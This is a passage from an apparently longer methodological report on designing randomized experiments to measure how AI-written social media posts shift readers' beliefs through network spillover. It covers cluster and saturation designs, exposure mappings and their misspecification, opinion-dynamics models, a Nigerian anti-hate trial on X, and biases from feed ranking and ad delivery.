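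Choosing the saturations matters as much as choosing the clusters. If every source adds to the effect, untreated readers average 54.9 in clusters with 82% saturation and 51.1 in clusters with 18%. The gap is 3.84 points for a difference of 64 percentage points in saturation, and extrapolating linearly to 100 percentage points gives the correct spillover effect of 6.

If hearing the argument once is enough, the same calculation greatly underestimates the spillover effect. Even at 18% saturation, 86% of untreated readers have at least one treated contact among ten and so have already heard the argument. The gap between the clusters is only 1.4 points, and extending the line gives an estimate of 2.1 points when the true effect is 10. An experiment therefore needs some clusters where nobody is treated, and preferably several saturation levels in between.

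Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, suggests checking for behaviour that spreads once enough friends adopt it by repeating the test with different shares of users treated. If the difference between treated and untreated users shrinks as the treated share rises, the behaviour is reaching the control group. The difference also shrinks in the congestion-charge example when one hearing is enough to change a belief.

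Researchers could avoid clusters by treating everybody in some periods and nobody in others. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (Zhao, 2024) describes how Uber switches a whole city between two pricing systems about every 160 minutes. This works for pricing because riders respond to the current price, but it doesn't suit beliefs because a post's effect on them can last into untreated periods. Beliefs also change with the news, and Trencséni's simulations show that even a small background drift between two periods can obscure the treatment effect.

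### When clustering is worth its cost

Clusters reduce bias only if they contain the relevant connections, and real social networks don't divide neatly. *Causal clustering* (2023) reports that using more clusters on Facebook's friendship and messaging networks consistently raised the bias and lowered the variance. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, found a similar trade-off in a Facebook network with about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion connections. The methods that kept more connections inside clusters usually made small effects harder to detect. Clusters of very unequal size often kept far more connections inside than equal ones did, for about the same loss of precision.

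In one of their experiments, clustering revealed an effect on creators that earlier tests had not detected. Facebook changed the reply buttons on Stories, which are short-lived posts. The earlier tests, which assigned each user separately, had found that viewers sent fewer emoji replies but had detected no effect on the people who made the stories. Interference would produce this result, because every creator had viewers in both groups. In the clustered test, viewers in treated clusters sent 23.8% fewer emoji replies and creators received 6.4% fewer. The number of people creating stories each day fell by 0.25%. The clusters contained only about 40% of the connections, so the full effect on creators was probably larger.

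As it does by default, Facebook ran the clustered test alongside one that randomized each person separately. Without interference, the two tests should give the same result apart from chance, so a gap larger than chance would likely produce is evidence of interference. The comparison also shows researchers afterwards whether clustering was worth the effort.

Trencséni gives a formula for how much clustering helps when people respond to changes in their friends. It extends the simple model used earlier for feed experiments, where d is the effect of changing one person's own feed, r is how far people follow the average change among their contacts, and the platform-wide effect is d / (1 − r). If a share φ of each person's connections stays inside the cluster, a clustered experiment finds

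difference between treated and untreated clusters = d / (1 − r × φ)

In this example, d = 1.5, φ = 0.4, and an experiment with separate coins has a standard error of 0.3. Typical error here means the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| | Weak influence (r = 0.1) | Strong influence (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True platform-wide effect | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Average estimate, separate coins | 1.50 | 1.50 |
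| Average estimate, clusters | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| Standard error at which clusters stop helping | 0.33 | 1.04 |

Clustering lowers the typical error when influence is strong, even if it triples the standard error. When influence is weak, a standard error about a tenth larger is enough to cancel the benefit. Researchers must choose a design before they know r, which is often one of the things they want to find out.

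How much clusters help also depends on the structure of the network. In Trencséni's simulations of how much people post, clusters reduced the error in networks with clear communities but barely helped when connections were random. Large clusters increased the error in networks where a few users had very many friends. Follow graphs often contain such users, so researchers should simulate the experiment on the actual network before choosing a design.

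### A trial with 73,136 users in Nigeria

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports the best worked example of these methods on a live platform, a trial on X. The treatment was a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate against other ethnic groups, and the outcome was what people posted. The trial is useful as a model of experimental design, but it did not test AI-written text or measure beliefs.

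The researchers looked for Nigerian accounts that had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that a language model classified as containing ethnic hate. Excluding isolated accounts and the most heavily connected ones left 80,154 participants. The researchers mapped who mentioned or reposted whom and divided the participants into 4,253 clusters of about 19 people each. They assigned each cluster to treatment or control with equal probability, then switched each person's assignment with probability 0.18. The sample fell to 73,136 because some accounts went inactive or became inaccessible.

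The video ran as an advert for 140 days, from November 2023 to April 2024, but X showed it to only 45.8% of the treatment group. Hate posts fell by 2.5% among everyone assigned to treatment, compared with everyone assigned to control (p = 0.032). Dividing 2.5% by the share reached gives an estimated fall of 5.5% among people who received the video. This estimate assumes that assignment had no effect on users in the treatment group who never received the advert, so it also assumes that nobody passed the message on to them.

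The evidence for a specific effect on hate is modest. Treated users posted 4.6% less of everything, so they may have used X less. They also appeared to have posted slightly less than the control group in the two months before the campaign. Jahani and colleagues think the treated users deleted some of their recent posts after seeing the video.

Jahani and colleagues also report that about 75% of the effect persisted for four months after the campaign. However, they estimated this from how well each user's change during the campaign predicted that user's change afterwards, so lasting changes in untreated users' habits would also raise the figure.

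To look for spillover between participants, the researchers used a 70% threshold to compare untreated users whose contacts were mostly treated with untreated users whose contacts were mostly untreated. They detected no difference (p = 0.77).

This is weak evidence that spillover is absent, because the participants had little contact with one another. Only 3.39% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants. If the video cut each participant's hate posts by 2.5%, and participants wrote 3.39% of the hate that a user saw, showing the video to all of them would reduce that hate by less than 0.1%. The connections also changed quickly. About 78% of the accounts that a participant reposted in one month did not appear in their reposts the next month. The researchers measured exposure using connections from before August 2023, so many of those connections were probably out of date when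 the campaign began.

The delivery of the adverts weakened any spillover further. Fewer than half of a user's "treated" contacts received the video. The researchers also withdrew an advert whenever somebody liked or reposted it, to stop it from reaching the control group, but this prevented the video itself from spreading in the most obvious way.

For the second spillover test, the researchers studied more frequent contact by picking 400 accounts outside the trial that participants had often reposted. Participants had made at least 37% of the reposts each account received, so they were a far larger part of its audience than of one another's circles. By chance, the lottery had treated a larger share of the audience for some accounts than for others. The researchers tested whether hate posts from the accounts with a larger treated share then received fewer reposts.

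For each extra percentage point of the audience assigned to treatment, hate reposts by participants fell by 2.9% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.4%). Reposts by people outside the trial fell by 2.1%, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The researchers calculated the p-values by simulating the whole lottery 10,000 times and checking how often chance alone produced a relationship as strong.

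The researchers calculated the study's headline result, a fall of over 50% in hate reposts, by applying the estimated effect of one percentage point of exposure to the accounts' actual exposure levels. They did not observe a fall of that size between two groups of accounts. The calculation assumes that each additional point has the same effect, and its result is as uncertain as the per-point estimate, whose interval spans a tenfold range. The estimate also depends on how the researchers measured exposure. When they gave more weight to reposts of more hateful content, which also changed which accounts they selected, the effect per point fell to 0.86% and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14).

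It is uncertain how the effect might have reached people outside the trial. If treated users had broken chains of reposts, outsiders should have become less likely to repost something after a participant had done so, but the order of reposts didn't detectably change. Jahani and colleagues suspect that X's ranking system showed posts to fewer people once those posts attracted less engagement, but they couldn't check this without access to the system.

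The main lesson for an experiment on AI-written posts is to choose readers who get much of what they read from accounts the experiment randomizes. A study on a local platform where 60 participating accounts write most of the posts about the congestion charge could reveal more about spillover than one with a much larger sample scattered across X.

### The sample size for a small change in belief

In the earlier example, the post has a 7-point effect on readers, but only one user in ten reads it, so the average effect is 0.7 points. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 0.03 standard deviations.

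The standard formula for comparing two equal groups, with an effect of δ standard deviations, is

people needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For δ = 0.03, this gives about 17,400 people per group.

Clustering raises the number of people needed because people in the same cluster tend to have similar beliefs, so each additional person adds less information. If each cluster has m people and their beliefs have correlation ρ, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The table gives the number of people needed per group when everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment.

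| People per cluster | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,400 | 17,400 |
| 19, as in the Nigerian trial | 20,600 | 33,100 |
| 200 | 52,200 | 191,000 |

The multipliers are larger when clusters vary in size. Flipping some assignments lowers the multipliers for a comparison of treated with untreated people, because members of a cluster no longer all share one treatment. In the Nigerian design, the correlation between two cluster members' treatments is 0.41. This shrinks the added term, so with 19 people per cluster and a belief correlation of 0.05, the multiplier falls from 1.9 to about 1.4.

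Measuring spillover requires a much larger sample, because few people are untreated and have mostly treated contacts. If everyone had ten contacts, all in their own cluster, the Nigerian design would put 8.2% of people in this group and leave 37% untreated with mostly untreated contacts. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the two groups would take about 129,000 people in total, before any increase to account for clustering. Assigning each person by a separate coin flip would raise that total to about 203,000.

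Researchers need far fewer people if they also ask about beliefs before the experiment. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 64% of the variance, and the basic requirement falls from 17,400 to about 6,300 people per group. The Nigerian trial and Facebook's system both use earlier behaviour in this way. In a study of beliefs, though, researchers have to persuade the same people to answer two surveys.

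### People who do not answer the survey

The Nigerian researchers could count posts without needing anyone to respond, and they still lost 9% of their participants. Surveys usually lose far more. If one person in ten answers, each group needs 174,000 invitations to get 17,400 answers.

In a clustered experiment, non-response increases the required sample slightly less than this suggests. With clusters of 19 and a belief correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs 33,100 people per group if everyone answers. If one in ten answers, each respondent has on average only 1.8 fellow respondents in the cluster, so their answers are less redundant. The experiment then needs about 190,000 people per group, which is less than six times as many. A reader's exposure also counts even if the reader's friends don't answer. The friends only have to be in the lottery, which is easy if the platform runs the experiment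 but difficult if everyone has to volunteer.

A larger sample can't fix the bias that arises when the treatment changes who answers. Suppose half of all readers support the congestion charge, with a score of 75, half oppose it, with a score of 25, and the posts change nobody's mind. In the control group, 10% of each camp answers, and the average is 50. In the treatment group, the posts annoy a few opponents, so only 9.5% of opponents answer, and the average among respondents rises to 50.6. This false effect of 0.6 points is nearly as large as the 0.7 points that the experiment was meant to detect.

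Jahani and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the share of lost accounts differed by only about 0.3 percentage points between their two groups, which could easily be chance. A survey of beliefs needs the same check, but equal response rates are not enough, because the posts could lead some opponents to skip the survey and an equal number of supporters to answer it. A survey before the experiment also lets researchers check whether the people who answered the final survey started with similar beliefs in both groups.

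## What happens when the exposure mapping is wrong?

Clusters and saturation levels can put enough people at each exposure, but researchers can't use them to check whether they defined exposure correctly. A mapping is misspecified if it leaves out something that changes outcomes. In the four-reader example, this happens if, over lunch, R3 tells R1, who follows only account A, about account B's post. Almost any simple mapping of a social platform will be misspecified, because people talk about what they have come to believe.

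### How much a one-step mapping can miss

A one-step mapping accounts only for a person's own treatment and the treatments of their direct contacts. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 opinion model shows how much this can leave out. In it, people repeatedly average the opinions they hear from their contacts but always give some weight to the opinion they started with. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites the view that no other opinion model has been tested in a consistent series of experiments with people, although Friedkin is one of the two researchers who expressed it.

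In each round, everyone updates as follows:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion perceived from contacts

The weight λ (lambda) measures stubbornness and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose AI-written posts make every message that people receive seem b points more favourable to the congestion charge. In the first round, everybody moves by (1 − λ)b. By the second round their contacts have moved too, which adds (1 − λ)²b, and so on. The final shift is

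(1 − λ)b + (1 − λ)²b + (1 − λ)³b + … = b(1 − λ)/λ

One-step influence is only the first term, and its share of the total is λ.

| Weight on initial opinion (λ) | One-step part | Final shift | One-step share | Rounds until the shift is 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2b | 0.25b | 80% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5b | b | 50% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8b | 4b | 20% | 11 |

If people are easily swayed, a one-step mapping misses most of the effect, and a short experiment would also miss much of it. The final shift is d / (1 − r), the formula used earlier for feed experiments, with d = (1 − λ)b and r = 1 − λ.

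The terms of the sum count walks through the network, and a walk can visit the same person more than once. Tom's opinion depends partly on what Maya wrote to him, so some of the influence that reaches Maya in two steps started with her. Suppose a person's messages carry the shift only if that person is treated. If Maya and Tom have no other contacts, every walk stays between them, and their two treatments explain the whole 4b. If everybody has ten mutual contacts who don't know one another, the treatments of a person and their direct contacts explain about 25% of the final shift when λ = 0.2, instead of 20%. In real networks, a person's contacts often know one another, which would raise the share further.

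A constant shift can't be exactly right either, because opinions have a maximum. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to study AI editing, with software that pulls every message part of the way towards a fixed position. By the paper's formula, if λ = 0.2 and each message keeps 90% of its original position, the network multiplies the initial bias by 2.9. The multiplier approaches 4 as the pull weakens.

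### What the estimate then means

Sävje proposes using the mapping only to define an effect, without claiming that it describes all the interference. This changes what the estimate means. Suppose R1 gains 4 points from reading A's post and 2 points from hearing about B's post over lunch.

| Who publishes | How the mapping counts R1 | R1's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unexposed | 50 |
| Only A | Exposed | 54 |
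| Only B | Unexposed | 52 |
| Both | Exposed | 56 |

R1 no longer has a single belief for each exposure. Sävje replaces it with an average over all the lottery results that give R1 that exposure:

ȳᵢ(d) = average of yᵢ(Z) over assignments with Dᵢ = d, weighted by their probabilities

If a separate fair coin flip decides each account's treatment, R1's average is 55 when exposed and 51 when unexposed, a difference of 4. Sävje calls the mean of these differences over all readers the expected exposure effect. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased for this effect, however wrong the mapping is.

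However, the expected exposure effect depends on the lottery. If one coin flip decides for both accounts, R1 ends at either 56 or 50, and the difference is 6. The reader, the posts and the mapping haven't changed, so a published exposure effect means little unless the researchers also describe how they assigned the treatments.

The averaging can also hide how effects combine. Suppose one post moves R1 to 54 and a second adds nothing. A's post then adds 4 points when B is silent and nothing when B publishes. If separate coin flips decide whether A and B publish, the estimator averages these effects to 2. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) separates effects that compare fixed conditions from effects that average over the assignments a policy could produce. The two agree when influences simply add up, but not in general.

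Sävje defends this kind of averaging by comparing it to an earlier change in how experimenters reported effects. They used to assume that a treatment had the same effect on everyone. When they stopped believing this, they began to report the average of effects that differ from person to person, and few would now object.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Sävje defines a reader's specification error as the difference between the reader's actual belief and the average for that exposure. With separate coins and the beliefs in the table, R1's error is +1 when B publishes and −1 when it doesn't. In a large experiment, even large errors have little effect on precision if they are mostly unrelated, as when thousands of readers have lunch with different friends, but they make the estimate much less precise if they all go in the same direction. Sävje's example of the second case is a vaccine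 trial so large that the lottery itself determines whether the population reaches herd immunity.

A trending topic could do the same on a platform. Suppose the posts shift exposed readers' beliefs by 8 points if the topic starts trending and by 2 if it doesn't, and the lottery makes each equally likely. The expected exposure effect is 5, but any single experiment will find about 2 or about 8, however many readers take part. The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it is based on variation among readers within one experiment, and the topic either trends for all of them or for none.

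### When the comparison has the wrong sign

Even with random assignment, an exposure comparison can have the wrong sign. In *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*, Leung (2024) gives an example of a person with three contacts, one of them especially influential. Treating a second contact always raises her outcome, whichever contact was treated first. But her outcome is 2 if only the influential contact is treated and 1.5 if only the other two are. If the trial produces only those two arrangements, people with two treated contacts have lower outcomes than people with one.

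The reversal can happen only when the mapping is wrong and the treatments depend on one another. Leung proves that when the treatments are independent, comparing different numbers of treated contacts gives an average of the effects of treating more contacts, however complicated the interference. He proves a similar result for two-stage saturation designs.

Weighted mappings don't have this protection. In another of Leung's examples, the mapping gives 3 points for a person's own treatment and 2 for each treated friend. An untreated person with two treated friends has an exposure of 4, while somebody treated alone has 3. If a person's own treatment matters much more than the mapping assumes, the higher exposure goes with the worse outcome, even though no treatment harms anyone and treatments are assigned by independent coin flips. Researchers who weight accounts by closeness or impressions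 run the same risk if their weights are wrong.

### Influence that fades with distance

Sävje's conditions are abstract, and it isn't obvious whether a realistic model of social influence would satisfy them. Leung (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference*, offers a condition that researchers can check against such models. They work out how much Maya's outcome changes on average when the treatments of everybody within s steps of her stay the same and everybody else's are redrawn. Under approximate neighbourhood interference, the largest such change for any person shrinks towards zero as s grows. If a one-step mapping were correct, that largest change would be exactly zero whenever s is at least 1.

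Leung shows that the condition holds in the standard model where a person's outcome depends on β times the average outcome of their contacts. Influence from beyond s steps is then at most a constant times β^s. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, 1 − λ replaces β. With λ = 0.2, the bound falls by a fifth with each step, to about a third of its initial value after five steps and a tenth after ten.

In return, researchers keep most of the statistical guarantees they would have had with a correct mapping. As the network grows, the estimate converges on the expected exposure effect and its errors follow the normal distribution, so the usual confidence intervals make sense. Leung also gives a variance formula that allows for correlation between people up to a chosen number of steps apart in the network. Like the ordinary formula for experiments without interference, it tends to overstate the uncertainty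 when effects differ between people.

The estimate still measures the same quantity. If the one-step part is 0.8b and the total is 4b, Leung's method can provide a trustworthy interval, but around a number close to 0.8b rather than the total.

The results also require that the network not expand too quickly, which is a problem on social platforms. If everyone has ten contacts and few of them overlap, each further step reaches about nine times as many people, while influence falls by only a fifth. The network then fails the condition under which Leung shows that the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. His conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

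Leung also considers contagion in which people adopt a behaviour once enough of their contacts have done so. His condition for this case is roughly that each person has, on average, fewer than one contact whose choice depends on what others do. Epidemiologists use a similar rule to predict whether an outbreak will die out. Leung's condition would probably fail for a claim that goes viral.

### Testing a mapping with the experiment's own data

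Researchers can try to test whether their mapping is wrong using the experiment itself. Most of these tests build on an idea from the statistician Ronald Fisher. If a treatment has no effect on anybody, each person's outcome would have been the same under any other result of the lottery. Researchers can therefore compare the pattern they observed with the patterns produced by simulated lotteries, as in the Nigerian trial.

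The hypothesis that nothing beyond one step matters is harder to test, because it allows for near effects of unknown size. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, solve this by constructing an artificial experiment inside the real one. A test for influence from contacts of contacts could work as follows:

1. Choose a set of focal readers, whose beliefs the test will use.
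2. Keep the actual treatments of the focal readers and their direct contacts, since the hypothesis allows those to matter.
3. Redraw everyone else's treatments many times, following the original rules of the lottery.
4. For each redraw, calculate how closely the focal readers' beliefs track the share of their contacts' contacts who are treated.
5. Reject the hypothesis if the real lottery shows a closer relationship than 95% of the redraws.

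If the hypothesis is true, none of the redraws could have changed a focal reader's belief, so the test's false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. Athey and colleagues use the same approach to test whether only the number of treated contacts matters and whether researchers can ignore weak ties.

Holding treatments fixed reduces the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real problem. With 200 focal readers who have ten separate contacts each, the test has to hold 2,200 people's treatments fixed. According to *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017), such tests may have too little power to be useful on fairly dense networks when the hypothesis allows for influence from immediate neighbours.

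A more basic reason that distant influence is hard to detect is that it varies little between readers. Suppose λ = 0.2, everybody follows ten people, none of these groups of ten overlap, and a separate fair coin flip decides each person's treatment. The table compares the influence from each distance with how much that influence typically varies between readers in the experiment.

| Steps away | Effect of treating everybody at that distance | Typical variation between readers |
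|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80b | 0.126b |
| 2 | 0.64b | 0.032b |
| 3 | 0.51b | 0.008b |
| 4 or more | 2.05b | 0.002b |

Half of the total effect comes from people at least four steps away, but this part hardly varies between readers, because each reader has thousands of people at that distance and about half of them are treated. Detecting the influence from two steps away takes about 16 times as many readers as detecting the influence of direct contacts. An experiment could easily fail to reject a one-step mapping that leaves out 80% of the effect. Randomising by cluster would help, because it makes the treated share vary more between readers.

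Other tests use the data differently, but the researcher still has to specify where to look for errors in the mapping. *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure* (2023) compares a mapping with a more detailed one that the researcher supplies. Tiwari and Basu (2026), in *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*, use the mapping to predict outcomes and then check whether the prediction errors are related to the treatments of people nearby in the network. They note that the basic version, which checks only direct contacts, cannot detect spillover from two or more steps away, and they provide a separate statistic for each distance.

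### Why no test can certify a mapping

Gao, Harshaw, Sävje and a coauthor (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models*, prove that low power is a problem for any test of an exposure mapping against a more detailed mapping, not just for the existing tests. Such a test may reject a correct mapping (a false alarm) or accept one that is badly wrong (a miss). The worst-case rates of these two errors always sum to at least one.

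A researcher who ignores the data and rejects the mapping at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%, which sum to one. No test has a lower worst-case sum. The theorem holds for every experimental design and any number of participants, even if outcomes have a fixed range and the departures from the mapping are as large as that range allows.

The proof constructs two kinds of world that produce identical data. In the simplest case, the hypothesis is that a treatment has no effect at all:

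- In one kind of world, a coin flip gives each person a belief of either 0 or 100, and the treatment never changes it.
- In the other, a coin flip gives each person an untreated belief of either 0 or 100, and treatment moves them to the opposite end of the scale.

In the second kind of world, the treatment has the largest possible effect on everybody. But in either kind, researchers see a list of zeros and hundreds that looks like a series of fair coin flips, no matter who receives the treatment. They observe each person only once, so they can't tell that the treated people in the second kind would otherwise have held the opposite belief. Any test must therefore reject equally often, on average, in the two kinds of world, and its worst-case performance can't be better than its average performance.

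The same construction can hide an error in a one-step mapping. Suppose each reader switches to the opposite end of the scale whenever a particular contact of a contact publishes an AI-written post, with a random half of readers switching upwards and the other half downwards. The data would look exactly as if nothing beyond one step mattered.

This scenario is strange, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary departures are undetectable. If AI-written posts generally pull people towards the view they argue for, distant influence moves most readers in the same direction, and a large enough experiment can detect it. But researchers have to assume this shared direction, because the data can't establish it. Observing the same readers under several lotteries would reveal the switching if earlier rounds had no lasting effect on their beliefs, which is another assumption. Gao and colleagues conclude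 that researchers should say which departures they want to detect and design tests for those. Researchers who won't rule out any departure have to accept that the mapping may be wrong.

They also construct a test that works under a stronger assumption. The null hypothesis is no interference, and the alternative is a linear-in-means model:

yᵢ = βᵢ₁ + βᵢ₂ × own treatment + βᵢ₃ × share of contacts treated

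Coefficients may differ from person to person. The squared outcome contains the term βᵢ₃² × (share treated)², so the test looks for this curvature. Because βᵢ₃² is never negative, people who react against their friends can't cancel out people who go along with theirs. The test rejects the hypothesis of no interference if the estimated average of βᵢ₃² exceeds a threshold that falls as the experiment grows. The false positive and false negative rates both go to zero in large samples, as long as the largest number of contacts anyone has grows more slowly than the fifth root of the number of people.

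The theorem may require a very large experiment. Suppose nobody has more than ten contacts, and treating all of a person's contacts shifts that person's belief by 6 points out of 100. The theorem's threshold falls below this effect only when the experiment has more than two trillion people. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold to make the proof work, so a better-tuned version could need far fewer. The result is best read as proof that restricting the alternative makes testing possible. Even then, the test covers only direct contacts.

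### Letting a neural network find the mapping

Huber, Kueck and Mattes (2026), in *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder*, try to learn the mapping from data. They train a neural network to predict each person's outcome from the social network and other people's treatments and characteristics. The neural network compresses these inputs into one number per person, the learned exposure. They then test whether a researcher's simpler mapping leaves something out by checking whether the learned exposure still helps to predict outcomes once the simpler exposure is known.

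In simulations, the test never rejected a correct mapping. It rejected one that left out contacts of contacts in 32% of runs with 500 people, 62.5% with 1,000 and 89.5% with 2,000. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because the simulations assumed that treated contacts always raise outcomes, by the same rule for everyone.

The simulation was also an easy case. The wrong mapping recorded only whether a person had at least one treated contact of a certain type. The simulated people had around 30 contacts each, and nearly half of those contacts qualified, so almost everybody had the same exposure and the mapping explained almost nothing. The spillover was also strong. Treating all the relevant contacts raised the outcome by five times the standard deviation of the random noise, and a persuasion experiment is unlikely to find an effect close to that size.

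The neural network in these simulations had two layers that pass information between contacts, so it could use information only from people within two steps of each user. In the Friedkin–Johnsen example with λ = 0.2, the first two steps account for 36% of the final shift. A learned exposure is also hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues therefore suggest that, after rejecting the simple mapping, researchers use the learned one mainly to estimate the direct effect. That helps measure how a post affects its own reader, but it doesn't explain how the belief spreads.

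### From an exposure effect to a policy

A platform deciding whether to restrict AI-written posts wants to know how the restriction would affect beliefs. Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan argue in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) that a misspecified exposure effect generally can't answer such a question. They accept Sävje's mathematics but doubt that the quantity he estimates is useful on its own.

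Their example is an experiment that assigns extra police officers to randomly chosen city blocks. An officer may prevent crimes on one block while offenders move to another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra officer prevents three crimes on the block and causes three more half a mile away. A mapping that covers only neighbouring blocks would show a fall of three crimes per officer, although the total number of crimes in the city has not changed.

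Auerbach and colleagues show that a misspecified spillover effect is a weighted sum of the true spillovers. The weights are never negative, but they can be almost any size, and they may be large where the spillovers are positive and small where they are negative. The estimate can therefore be large when the policy does nothing, or small when the policy has a large effect. They add that a nonzero spillover estimate is still evidence against the hypothesis of no spillovers, and that if all spillovers have the same sign, the estimate reveals that sign.

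The second exception matters for AI-written posts. If influences add up and none is negative, a one-step estimate from an experiment with separate coins has the right sign and is a lower bound on the total effect, as 0.8b was for 4b. Backlash removes that guarantee. A campaign for the congestion charge might raise support among its readers by 4 points, but also become notorious and lower support among everybody by 5 points. The exposure comparison would still show a 4-point gain, because the backlash affects exposed and unexposed people equally.

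Researchers can instead estimate the policy's effect directly. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (He and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) does this for two-stage designs, which assign a policy, such as a saturation level, to each cluster. It estimates how outcomes would differ if every cluster received one policy rather than the other. One of the trials that motivated the work offered people in some South African communities a small payment to use an HIV home-test kit. People were more likely to test if their relatives had also received the offer, and those relatives often lived in other communities, so a simple comparison of communities was hard to interpret.

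Their method needs a list of the people whose treatments could affect each participant, but it doesn't assume anything about how those treatments combine. It can, for example, give more weight to a participant if the treatments around them would be more common under the policy than in the experiment. A participant's friends could each have a different effect, and some effects could cancel others out, without biasing the estimate. Researchers who are unsure whom to list can guard against omissions by including extra people.

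But a longer list makes the estimate less precise. Suppose each account in the experiment has an independent 50% chance of publishing AI-written posts, and the policy of interest would raise this to 60%. Reweighting by the ratio of probabilities multiplies the variance by roughly 1.04 for each person on the list. For a reader and ten contacts, the variance grows by about half. Adding a hundred contacts of contacts makes it about 78 times as large as it would be without reweighting, and adding a thousand people from the next step makes the estimate useless.

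He and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that each person's list has a definite end. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model it doesn't, because everyone connected to Maya by any chain of contacts has some influence on her. Researchers have to cut the list off somewhere and accept the bias from leaving people out. Even to make the shortest list, they have to know whose posts reach Maya.

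## Can researchers know what each user saw?

Researchers often build their list of contacts from the follow graph, the record of who follows whom, because it is easier to get than a record of what people saw. But a user can follow an account for years without seeing any of its posts, and can see posts from accounts they have never heard of.

### Following, eligibility, display and reading

Studies often treat four things as one. Maya may follow the account that publishes an AI-written post. The post may be eligible for her feed, meaning the ranking system considers it when she opens the app. The system may display it on her screen, which counts as one impression. Finally, she may read it.

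Suppose an account has 1,000 followers, and its post shifts each reader's opinion of the congestion charge by 7 points. The table divides the same total change by the number of people at each stage (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | People | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the account | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| Open the app while the post is eligible | 600 | 0.35 |
| Have the post on their screen | 300 | 0.7 |
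| Read it | 30 | 7 |

Each of the four averages is correct for a different group of people. The choice among them also determines how many people a study needs, since detecting an effect of 0.21 points takes about eleven times as many people as detecting one of 0.7.

In a chronological feed, a follower who scrolls far enough will see the post. A ranked feed weakens the link between following an account and seeing its posts, because it can leave out posts from followed accounts and add posts from strangers. Suppose the post is shown to 30% of readers who follow an account that published it, and to 10% of readers who follow only accounts that did not. Exposure then differs by only 20 percentage points between the groups, so an effect of 0.7 per person shown the post appears as a difference of 0.14.

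Dividing 0.14 by 0.2 gives 0.7 again. This correction, also used in the Nigerian trial, fails here too if readers pass the argument on.

Even when researchers have the impression records, comparing people who saw the post with people who didn't would undo the randomisation. Suppose half of an account's 1,000 followers support the charge, with a score of 70, and half oppose it, with a score of 40. The ranking system displays the post to 50% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents, and nobody changes their mind. The people who saw it would still average 65 and the others 50.7, a gap of more than 14 points.

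A platform can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to groups after the ranking system has selected the post for them. Just before the page loads, the software replaces the post for the control group. Researchers can then compare people who saw the post with people who would have seen it without the replacement. A browser extension can do the same for its volunteers. Neither method shows whether anyone read the post, although the time it spent on the screen gives a rough idea.

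### Adverts that find different readers

If researchers buy adverts to compare an AI-written text with a human-written one, the two texts may reach different kinds of people, because advertising systems usually show each advert to the people predicted to respond to it.

Suppose neither text changes anybody's mind. The system shows the AI-written advert to an audience of 60% supporters and 40% opponents, and the human-written advert to an audience with the opposite mix. If supporters score 70 and opponents score 40, as before, the average survey scores of the two audiences are 58 and 52, so the AI-written text appears to be 6 points more persuasive. Adjusting for age and sex would help only as far as they explain who is shown which advert, which may also depend on years of clicks that the researchers can't see.

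Randomly dividing users between the two adverts doesn't solve this problem if the system still chooses whom to reach within each half. Researchers can fairly compare everyone assigned to one text with everyone assigned to the other, including people who never saw an advert, but this measures the combined effect of the text and its delivery. If the AI-written text does better, it may be because it reached more people or more persuadable people. That may not matter to a campaign manager, but measuring the effect of authorship requires making the system deliver both texts identically, for example by choosing the audience before the text.

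The Nigerian trial was less affected, because it compared one video with no video and counted everybody assigned to either group. Ranked feeds can cause the same bias as adverts do when researchers compare two unpaid posts.

### When the treatment changes the network

The exposure mappings described so far treat a person's contacts as fixed, but on a platform the treatment can change them. If Maya clicks on an AI-written post in the first week, the ranking system may show her more posts from that account in the second. Her exposure in the second week then depends on how she reacted in the first, so people with high exposure will tend to be those who liked what they read.

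The accounts that users follow also change. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and in the Nigerian trial, most of the accounts that participants reposted changed from month to month.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* reports an experiment that let participants choose their contacts. The researchers recruited 1,265 people between October and December 2024 and put them into live sessions of 10 to 28. Each session had three rounds:

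1. Participants read a political statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, rated how far they believed it on a five-point scale, and explained why.
2. Participants in the control group saw responses from three other people. Those in the treatment group saw responses from two people and a bot. Everyone could then change their rating.
3. Participants saw six responses, including the bot's in the treatment group, and chose three of the six to follow.

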